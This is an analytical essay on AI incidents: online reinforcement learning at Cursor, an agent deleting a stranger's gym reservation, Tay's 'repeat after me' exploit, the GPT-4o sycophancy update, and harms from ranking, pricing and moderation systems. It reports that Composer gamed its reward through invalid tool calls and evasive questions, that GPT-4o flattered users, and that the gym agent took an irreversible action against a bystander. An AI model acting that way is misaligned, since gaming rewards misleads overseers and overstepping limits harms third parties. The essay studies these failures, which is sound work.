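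Online learning, in which a system updates its model from data it collects while in use, suits decisions that are frequent, low-stakes and quick to score. Recommendation is a typical case. A news site can use a bandit algorithm to choose which headline to show. The algorithm mostly shows the headline with the best record of clicks, but sometimes shows another in case its record is poor only because few people have seen it. Similarly, an online shop can charge some customers a slightly different price to learn how demand responds.

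Exploration is riskier in industrial control, which Amodei and colleagues name as an area where badly chosen exploration could cause serious problems. An obvious precaution is to set fixed limits on what the controller can try. If a controller varies a cooling plant's settings to find a cheaper way of running it, for example, the plant's designer can confine the trials to temperatures that the equipment tolerates.

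The clearest published accounts of online reinforcement learning in a language model product come from Cursor, an AI code editor. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion with a keystroke. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the Tab model handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor retrained the model on accepted and rejected suggestions and released new versions to users frequently throughout the day. Jain describes this as unusual, because most other providers train on fixed datasets and release a named model every few months.

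In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward learns to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below that. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

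Training uses a policy gradient method. The model's behaviour is partly random, and each update makes rewarded actions more probable and penalised ones less so. Formally, the update follows an estimate of

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s, θ) × R(s, a)]

where J is the average reward, θ the model's weights, s the state of the user's code, a the action and R the reward. The term π(a|s, θ) is the probability that the model takes that action in that state. The estimate is valid only if the actions come from the version that Cursor is improving, so after each update Cursor has to give the new version to users and watch what happens. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

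This method has no separate exploration rate. If the model shows a certain suggestion 80% of the time and nothing the other 20%, both outcomes supply training data, and no single suggestion has to be labelled "exploratory". The formula N × e × q is still useful for estimating scale, but an outsider couldn't infer the exploration rate e from the product's behaviour, and even Cursor would have to define it first.

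Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, a coding agent that can edit files and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes) from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the weights. It runs a set of tests on the new version before releasing it. When Cursor compared versions among real users, the updated agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

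The training also produced two unwanted behaviours. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. The share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

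Both behaviours are reward hacking, because they raised the score without the model doing the work. Exploration contributed to both, since training can reinforce a broken tool call only after the model has produced one. Users presumably met some needless questions and failed calls in the meantime, but probably nobody would submit such a nuisance to an incident database. The public knows about these behaviours because Cursor chose to describe them.

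Jackson and colleagues mention no damage from an exploratory action. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because a company's post about improving its product is unlikely to report such damage. The test before each release guards against a version that is worse overall, but it can't undo harm from the actions that supplied the training data. Cursor also expects future agents to work for hours between responses from the user. The user would then judge a complete piece of work each time, but the agent could do more damage before anyone looked at it.

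Even Composer's weights are fixed between versions, so it differs from an ordinary model partly in how often it is updated, every five hours rather than every several months. Learning during deployment can also go wrong without exploration, as when users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016.

### Why the harm is hard to trace

Suppose a shop sells a $20 item a million times and charges $21 in 1% of sales to learn how customers respond. Ten thousand customers each pay an extra dollar, or $10,000 in total. If an agent lost $10,000 from one customer's account, the customer would complain and a journalist might write about it. A customer who overpays by a dollar is unlikely to notice, and would not know that the price was an experiment.

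Small harms can also add up in a coding product. Tab handles 400 million requests a day. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of them led to an exploratory suggestion and one such suggestion in a million introduced a serious bug. That would produce four serious bugs a day. The programmer who accepted the suggestion would find the bug weeks later, among many that people had written themselves, and would have no reason to connect it with how Cursor trains its model.

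If the developer's logs record the probability of each action at the time, it can compare the results of likely and unlikely actions, whereas an outsider sees only the total. In the earlier table, the learner caused 30 harms in its first million decisions and the frozen model caused 20. If 5% of these harms reach public reports, the learner would produce 1.5 reports on average and the frozen model 1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

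Harm from exploration by recommendation and pricing systems could therefore be common without appearing in the databases. Most of it is probably too slight to count as an incident on any reasonable definition. Designers have the strongest reason to prevent exploration in the cases that would matter, where a single trial can do serious and irreversible damage.

### Exploration with fixed weights

An agent built on a frozen language model can learn something without changing its weights. For example, it can send a request to a website and use the reply to choose its next step. The reply becomes part of the context, the text the model uses to produce its next output. Researchers call this in-context learning. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, the laboratories are currently betting that in-context learning over long enough periods could make weight updates unnecessary.

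Whether such an agent explores depends on what counts as learning. Transformer defines learning as a change in a model's weights, so under that definition a frozen agent cannot learn and therefore cannot explore. Amodei and colleagues describe exploration only in terms of learning about the environment. An agent that sends a request to find out whether a website will accept it seems to fit that description well, although they wrote with reinforcement learning in mind.

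The earlier claim that a frozen model causes no harm from exploration holds only for exploration that serves to update the weights. A frozen model can still cause harm through trials within a task. The expected number of harmful actions is the number of tasks times the number of risky trials per task times the chance of harm per trial. If an agent carries out a million tasks with one risky trial each, and one trial in 1,000 causes harm, the expected number is 1,000.

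Frozen weights may even make this worse. The learner in the earlier table could explore less as it gained experience, but a frozen agent that keeps no notes starts each task without anything it learned in the last one. Thousands of copies may therefore test the same interface in the same harmful way.

### The gym waiting list

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, dated 30 April 2026, describes a real case of this kind. Andrew Bird, an Australian who works for an AI company, had set up an agent to book popular gym classes. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found that the booking software's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, did not enforce some of the gym's rules. The agent could book classes months before they were supposed to open and cancel other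 members' reservations.

Bird was fourth on the waiting list for one class when the agent removed the person in first place. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes its message to him: "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The agent added that the cancellation had gone through and Bird was now third. When Bird asked it to undo the cancellation, the agent replied that it could not put the person back. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the stranger would have had to rejoin at the end of the list.

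This can reasonably be called unsafe exploration. The agent's message describes the cancellation as a test, and the wording suggests that the agent was not sure it would work. From the result, the agent learned that the system did not check who was cancelling whose place. The test was irreversible and harmed someone who had no part in the task. The agent could have learned this more safely by reporting the suspected flaw and asking Bird before touching anyone's booking. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026), a study of 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, likewise describes an agent that was exploring an API and testing what it could do.

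The main argument against the label is that the cancellation also served Bird's goal. Strictly, an action is exploration only if the agent chose it partly for the information it would provide. If the agent would have cancelled the booking even if it had been certain of the outcome, it was only using a flaw to move its user up the list.

The order of events matters here, and the reports disagree about it. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent had already cancelled the booking, unprompted and as part of testing, when Bird asked whether it could move him up. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and IBTimes UK both put his request first, and Axios adds that the agent then discovered the flaw and used it. A cancellation before the request looks more like a test, although the agent already had the task of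 getting him into classes. If the request came first, the agent's pursuit of Bird's goal is enough to explain the cancellation.

IBTimes UK reports that the agent apologised and said it should have tested the move before making it for real. This seems to conflict with the claim that the cancellation was a test, unless the agent meant a test that could not affect a real member. A language model also generated both statements, and a model's explanation of its own action may not match what led to it. The agent's full log would help by showing the order of the requests and anything the model wrote before the cancellation.

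Official accounts do not describe the case as exploration. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government intelligence and cyber-security agency, linked it to specification gaming, in which a system achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), the agent exploited a security flaw to move its owner up the list. Wang and colleagues describe the agent as exploring, but they use the case to illustrate "no effective repair", one of 12 failure modes in their scheme, none of which is named for exploration.

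The label seems justified if learning within a task counts as learning and a coder may apply more than one label. If only one is allowed, specification gaming or negative side effect probably fits better, because the stranger would have lost the place whether or not the agent learned anything from the cancellation.

The evidence for exploration nearly didn't become public. Bird's *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* says that the agent could cancel other members' reservations but does not describe the removal as a test. The database entry lists only one other report, a news story by the Australian broadcaster ABC. ASD dates that story to 10 August, more than three months after the incident date. A coder with only Bird's account would have read about a security flaw and found no sign of an experiment.

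## Tay and later cases of models changed by their users

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, is well documented to have posted racist abuse. The usual explanation, that Twitter users taught it to do so in less than a day, is much less certain because many of its worst posts seem to have involved no learning.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and two messaging services. The bot imitated a 19-year-old American girl for an audience aged 18 to 24. According to Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016), Microsoft wanted to study how people converse, and promised on its website that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. The company had built the bot from public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians.

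Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day's events on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A thread about Tay appeared at 11:00 on 4chan, an anonymous message board. For almost six hours its users provoked the bot more or less at random, and Thomas judged that they did it no lasting damage. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Someone posted instructions for this on 4chan five minutes later.

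Tay signed off shortly after midnight, having posted more than 96,000 tweets according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Over 16 hours that is about 100 a minute, far too many for one person to check before they appeared. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft apologised on 25 March in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack". On 30 March the company accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and the bot posted about drugs before Microsoft withdrew it again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

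### How much Tay learned

Users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets. The Verge searched Tay's posts and found that users had often told the bot what to say. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, claims that dictation caused almost all the offensive tweets among the tens of thousands its author examined. Users would then publish a screenshot of Tay's reply without the request, so the reply looked like Tay's own opinion. Nobody seems to have published a count, and the examples flyingpenguin shared were not a random sample, so it is safer to say "many" than "almost all", which depends on one person's reading.

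Tay composed some offensive tweets itself. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes Tay answering a question about whether the Holocaust happened by calling it made up. Tay also called feminism a cancer and, within the same 15 hours, declared its love for feminism. flyingpenguin dismisses the evidence of bad learning as a couple of illogical sequences, but that description does not fit the Holocaust answer.

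Tay could have composed a tweet without having learned it from users, though. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) uses the Gervais reply as evidence that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. Thomas thinks the reply was an ordinary mistake by a system that joins phrases from a large body of text, and such a mistake could happen without any input from 4chan. Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, gives an example of a witty reply that duplicated one from a month earlier, and argues that many of the most notorious tweets were near copies of old text. On that view, the training data was toxic before the launch, and Tay may not have learned online at all.

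Thomas originally wrote that dictated phrases entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations. He withdrew the claim the same day, after searching for examples and finding none. The claim still appears in PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which records that users skewed Tay's dataset with "repeat after me".

Several quite different mechanisms could have produced what people saw:

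| Possible mechanism | What would change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tay repeats text on request | Nothing in the model | Many examples, found by The Verge and flyingpenguin |
| Tay adapts to one user | A stored profile of that user | Microsoft's description of the product |
| Tay reuses text from earlier conversations | The stored text, but not necessarily the weights | An outside expert's guess, in Wired |
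| Microsoft retrains the network during the day | The weights | No technical account; only general claims that Tay learned |

The profile held details such as a nickname, favourite food and postcode, according to Inverse's *5 Big Questions About Tay, Microsoft's Failed A.I. Twitter Chatbot* (2016). Dennis Mortensen, the expert in Wired, ran a company that made a scheduling assistant and based his guess partly on an earlier Microsoft chatbot. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist writing in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), also thought Tay recorded users' words, cut them up and reassembled them, but he was reluctant to call that learning.

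It is therefore unknown how much Tay's parameters changed, if at all. Microsoft could have found out by asking the morning and evening versions of Tay the same questions from new accounts, but none of these sources reports such a comparison. Wang and colleagues nevertheless classify Tay as "accumulated behavioral drift", with harmful inputs steering its later responses. This summarizes the press coverage fairly, but it assumes that the inputs changed Tay's later responses, which is disputed.

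Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after activation. The developer went through the logs and traced the change to one particularly vitriolic user. Months later the bot was less racist but still relapsed occasionally. This is only an anecdote from an online forum, but it is better evidence of drift than the Tay case because the developer had the logs, which nobody outside Microsoft had for Tay.

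### Exploration, poisoning and missing filters

Tay is not a case of unsafe exploration in the 2016 sense, because none of the accounts describes Tay trying out replies to see how people would react. Even if Microsoft did update the model from conversations, the harm came from what hostile people put into the data. With exploration switched off, Tay would still have posted the tweets that users dictated to it.

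The people on 4chan, by contrast, did explore, trying one input after another until they found one that worked, which they then shared. Microsoft also described Tay as an experiment, so Tay would count as unsafe exploration under the broader definition that Raji and Dobbe applied to the Uber crash. But that definition covers a company's decision to run a trial in public, not how the chatbot chose its words.

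Microsoft's explanation, a coordinated attack, fits the timeline. A poisoning attack corrupts the data that a model learns from, so that the model behaves worse afterwards. Dictation counts as poisoning only if the dictated text influenced later replies, and Thomas found no sign that it did. If some of the composed tweets drew on the trolls' messages, poisoning would explain those. If Tay was poisoned, it is a security case, a category that the 2016 list leaves out.

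Missing safeguards explain more of the evidence, because without safeguards abuse from any source could get through. Hammond lists the obvious ones: a list of terms to avoid, a rule against learning from a single user, a ban on tweeting newly learned material, and a human moderator. Microsoft had installed some protection. Thomas shows that Tay had a prepared response about Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world, but it evidently had no adequate one about Hitler. Sinders (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, also blamed design and inadequate testing.

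Thomas thinks Tay's "repeat after me" command was a leftover that testers should have removed. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traces it to ALICE, an old open-source library of chatbot rules. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. When he typed "repeat after me" into a public version of ALICE, the program replied with three dots, although a similar command, "repeat this", did work. flyingpenguin calls his analysis "scientific proof", but Thomas warned that he had no access to Tay's code and could be wrong. The command's origin matters less than the fact that a fixed rule can repeat text without learning.

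Distributional shift is a weaker explanation. Microsoft had run a similar chatbot, Xiaoice, in China for more than a year, and millions of young people used it without turning it racist. Wired suggests that this success gave the company confidence to try one in the United States. A command that repeats text works the same way on American Twitter as anywhere else, so the change of environment mainly explains why Microsoft did not expect the abuse. It could also explain some of the tweets Tay composed itself, if Tay handled hostile questions badly because it had rarely received them.

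### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of a fault in ChatGPT is more informative about how users can change a model. On Thursday 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI clearly saw the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

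OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' reactions entered the training. OpenAI trains each update with reinforcement learning before release, using several reward signals to score the model's responses. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

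A simplified version of the reward shows how that can happen:

R = (1 − w) × P + w × U

Here P is a response's score on the primary signal, U is its score on user feedback, and w is the weight given to user feedback. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. These figures are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

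| Weight on user feedback | Reward for candid reply | Reward for flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 | Candid |
| 35% | 0.695 | 0.64 | Candid |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 | Flattering |

If two changes each add 15 percentage points to the weight, either one alone is harmless, but together they reverse what training rewards. In its early assessment, OpenAI similarly believed that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial individually but may have made the model sycophantic in combination. OpenAI did not report any experiment in its two posts in which it removed one change at a time.

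OpenAI's accounts also leave some doubt about how new it was to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes this feedback as a regular part of teaching the company's models, whereas the later account describes it as an addition in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, believed this was the first time OpenAI had added such a reward. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

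### Why the tests missed it

Results from OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

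The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The trial users seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But the company had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a good result on the same measure added little information, because people who reward flattery during training will probably reward it in a trial too.

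Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable measurements and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

### Why a slow loop looks like a bad release

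Tay's users saw the result of a command within seconds. Feedback from ChatGPT's users takes much longer to change the model. Some users rate its answers, and OpenAI trains a new version partly on those ratings, tests it and releases it to everyone. The company made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The weights stay fixed between releases, so this is not online learning, but the model does change in response to how people use it.

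When that process goes wrong, an outsider sees a product that has become worse within days. Nobody attacked it, and the company can fix it by restoring the old version. Willison (2025), in a blog entry also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's second account to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. The comparison is apt, and a reporter without that account would reasonably have described the incident as a botched update. A transcript of a sycophantic conversation does not show whether the flattery came from users' ratings, a new system prompt or some other change.

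The users whose ratings contributed to the fault could not have known about their part in it. Each pressed a button because an answer pleased them, and OpenAI combined their ratings with those of many others. The change was abrupt enough for the company to notice over a weekend. If it had been spread over five updates, each a little more flattering than the last, there might have been no clear date on which anything went wrong. Even with the abrupt change, a database editor who read OpenAI's posts would find an event and a cause but no identified victim.

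### A scalable oversight failure?

The GPT-4o update is probably the clearest public candidate for a failure of scalable oversight, because OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, a quick substitute for careful judgement. A rating takes a second, but finding out whether weeks of conversation have left someone better informed, or more dependent on flattery, takes much longer. In its first account, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and that it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Relying on short-term feedback closely resembles judging the cleaning robot by visible dirt. The update is also a better match than IBM's cancer tool, because OpenAI's model reached the public.

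On the other hand, a person can often spot flattery in a single reply, and OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged it. Testing for sycophancy before release would have cost little compared with training the model. OpenAI also overruled the testers' doubts. To that extent, the failure lay in the release decision, since the company could have judged the model better than it did.

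Reward hacking is another plausible label, because the model raised its score by pleasing people instead of helping them. Both labels can apply, since a signal that is easy to collect creates the opportunity for reward hacking, and more thorough judgement might remove it. A coder who can choose only one label would probably pick reward hacking or record a faulty update, since both are easier to see from outside than a shortage of careful judgement during training.

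OpenAI could test the oversight interpretation by asking people to study long series of conversations with both versions, without telling them which was which. If they preferred the older version while quick ratings favoured the new one, the quick ratings had steered training in the wrong direction. If they also preferred the new version, more time per judgement would not have helped, and the fault would lie in what OpenAI asked people to judge.

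## Recommender, pricing and moderation harms as side effects of an objective

Systems that rank posts, set prices or remove videos use formulas that score a few things and ignore the rest. If side effects are common anywhere outside the laboratory, they should be common in these systems. In the AI Incident Database's GMF labels, content recommendation is a known goal of the system in 16 incidents and automated content curation in 15. One incident can have both labels, so together they cover between 16 and 31 incidents. Autonomous driving is a known goal in 37, although far more people have used a recommendation system than have ridden in a self-driving car.

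The tags alone don't show how many of these harms were side effects, because that depends on what each formula left out.

### Subtracting damage from the reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed the idea of penalising a system for changing its surroundings. In their approach, the designer subtracts a weighted distance from the reward:

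adjusted reward = R − k × d(s, s′)

Here R is the task reward, s is the state that results from an action, s′ is a baseline state, and d is the distance between the two states. The designer chooses k, which sets how large the penalty is for a given amount of change.

Suppose a video site can recommend video A, video B or nothing. Video A has an engagement score of 10 and does side damage of 4, while video B scores 9 and does side damage of 1.

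| Option | Engagement | Side damage | Score if k = 0 | Score if k = 0.5 | Score if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 10 | 4 | 10 | 8 | −30 |
| Video B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 8.5 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system picks A when the penalty weight k is below one third and B when k is between one third and 9. Above 9, it does best by recommending nothing, which is harmless but useless. The designer has to decide how much engagement a unit of damage is worth, because the formula doesn't determine that.

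A weighted penalty is still more flexible than a ban. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that breaks a vase to save a few steps with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out both. With a suitable weight k, the penalty outweighs the small gain from the shorter path but not the large reward for the omelette.

### The choice of baseline

The harder problem is choosing the baseline state, s′. If it is the starting state, the system resists changes made by other people, as the cleaning robot would. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, such an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before it reaches a hungry customer, because eating it is irreversible. A social network with the same baseline would try to keep its users' friendships and opinions as they were when they joined.

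Comparing the result with a world in which the agent did nothing avoids that, but creates another perverse incentive. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt, and the vase would otherwise break when it reached the end. An intact vase then counts as a departure from the baseline, so the agent can collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt to restore the baseline outcome.

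Krakovna and colleagues prefer a stepwise baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its most recent action. With this baseline, the agent gains nothing by undoing its good work. To catch delayed damage, they also project the actual state and the baseline state forward with the agent inactive and compare the results.

Delayed damage is the main concern with a recommendation system. Skipping one video out of thousands would barely change a teenager's month, so the penalty for each video is close to zero unless the projection captures its small contribution to a habit.

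The designer also needs a way to measure distance. Some earlier methods asked only whether the system could get back to the baseline, which makes breaking one vase as bad as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures the average loss of access to possible states:

d(s, s′) = (1/n) × Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all n possible states x, and reach measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Suppose a room has 10 possible arrangements, all of which remain reachable if the robot stands still. Breaking one vase makes 2 of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.2, while breaking every vase makes 8 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.8.

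Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalises actions that change how well it could do on them. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment can no longer do many other jobs, so it is penalised even if nobody mentioned the equipment. Randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to make the agents cautious. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents in simple environments avoided side effects although nobody had specified what counted as one.

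These methods are some way from use on a real platform. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to set the penalty's weight and no guarantee about how often the agent will do damage. The method also protects the agent's own ability to pursue other goals. A recommendation system that deprives a child of an hour of sleep loses none of that ability, so it might not be penalized.

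The formula is still useful for examining past harms, because it shows that calling a harm a "side effect" requires establishing an objective, something outside that objective that was harmed, and a baseline for comparison.

### Facebook's ranking change of 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that prompted "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal used leaked internal documents to describe how Facebook scored these interactions. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or plain reshare earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook adjusted the points for how close the people were to each other.

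In an invented example, a holiday photograph gets 100 likes and 2 substantial comments, for 160 points. A political insult gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 20 substantial comments from people arguing, for 670 points. Long arguments earned as much as friendly conversations of the same length because the formula left out whether people were glad to have had them. It also left out whether the post was true.

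According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties complained that the change had pushed them towards attacks on their opponents. Staff at one Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. These accounts suggest that the change had an effect, but parties have other reasons to go negative and a motive to blame Facebook.

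The best evidence of a causal link comes from a change that The Washington Post reported in October 2021. Facebook had reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020, and its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were no less active.

The size of the harm depends heavily on the baseline. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some Facebook users a feed in date order for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users saw less uncivil content than people with the usual ranking, but more content from untrustworthy sources. The experiment found no significant effect on political polarisation. Facebook argued that political divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before it existed.

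The official record describes the case quite differently. Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the documents, filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that Facebook had misled its investors. Someone searching legal records would therefore find an allegation about disclosure. Under the MIT labels, the case would probably count as toxic content or false information.

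### Surge pricing during the Sydney siege

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people tried to leave the area, Uber's fares rose to about four times the normal level, with a minimum of A$100. Uber's pricing system automatically raised fares when requests exceeded the supply of cars, to attract drivers and ration rides. It did not take into account why people were requesting rides, so it raised fares during the siege just as it would after a concert.

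The cause is clearer here than in the Facebook case because Uber itself said the increase was automatic. The company at first defended the fares on its Sydney account as a way to bring more drivers into the area. It then offered free rides out of the city centre, promised refunds and later apologised for not stopping the surge sooner.

Normal fares are an awkward baseline for judging the harm. Each passenger would have paid less, but fewer drivers might have come, and some people would then have waited longer near the siege. The company eventually avoided this trade-off by offering free rides at its own expense, but the pricing system did not have that option.

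It is also doubtful that a high fare is a *side* effect of a system whose job is to set fares. The fare was the system's own output, unlike the broken vase, which is separate from the box that the robot has to deliver. It is more natural to say that Uber let a rule operate in conditions where it shouldn't have applied. Uber already knew about the problem, since in July 2014 it had agreed with New York's attorney general to limit its fares during emergencies.

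Critics called the episode price gouging, the term many American states use in laws against excessive prices in emergencies. A coder using GMF might label it "generalization failure". Neither term refers to an incomplete objective, although "generalization failure" fairly describes a rule that worked badly in unusual conditions.

### Removal of war-crimes evidence

In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find and remove violent extremist videos more quickly. Thousands of videos from the war in Syria disappeared, including some that activists had posted to document attacks on civilians. The objective was to remove as much prohibited material as possible, preferably before many people saw it, and it gave little or no weight to a video's value as evidence. Footage can be both propaganda and evidence. In August 2017, for example, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant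 for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, that relied partly on videos of killings posted on social media.

For *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 pieces of social media content cited in its own reports and found that 619 of them, or 11%, were gone. The Syrian Archive, a group that preserves such material, told Human Rights Watch that 21% of the roughly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had saved were no longer available on the site.

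These figures are upper limits on how much of the two collections was removed automatically, because some people delete their own videos and human moderators remove others. An outsider usually sees only that a link has stopped working.

YouTube gave better evidence about automation in 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its human reviewers at home. The company relied more on software and said it had accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas, including violent extremism. Removals for violent extremism more than tripled. YouTube knew it would remove more legitimate videos and judged that leaving dangerous ones online would be worse.

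The baseline here is simple, because without the removal the video would have stayed up. Relative reachability also suggests a remedy, since a penalty based on it would favour hiding a video and keeping a copy over deleting it permanently. A platform that keeps a copy can still restore the video or give it to a court.

A platform would count a lost video in its own statistics as a successful removal under its extremism policy, or as a reinstatement if the uploader appeals and wins. The uploader may be unable to appeal because they are dead or in hiding. Human rights groups call the removal a loss of evidence, but nobody can report the loss unless an investigator knows that the video existed.

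### The trials over social media design

American courts have recently examined the objectives of social media platforms in far more detail than a news report usually can. In the first case to go to trial, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or K.G.M., sued Instagram's owner, Meta, and Google's YouTube. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, a majority of jurors also found that the companies knew of possible harm to minors and failed to warn users adequately. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it as punishment for acting with "malice, oppression or fraud", and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta.

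Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that the judge had told jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The jury therefore had to judge features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The companies had to be a "substantial factor" in Kaley's problems, but not the only cause.

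That test partly avoids the baseline problem, because the jury needed only to decide that Instagram had made a substantial difference to Kaley's mental health. Calculating d(s, s′) would require estimating how she would have fared without it. Meta argued that her mental health had suffered for other reasons, including a turbulent home life. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July.

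New Mexico's case against Meta led to more detailed findings. In March a jury counted 75,000 violations of state consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. On 6 August 2026, after a second trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay $567 million towards repairing the harm, including $420 million for treatment, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

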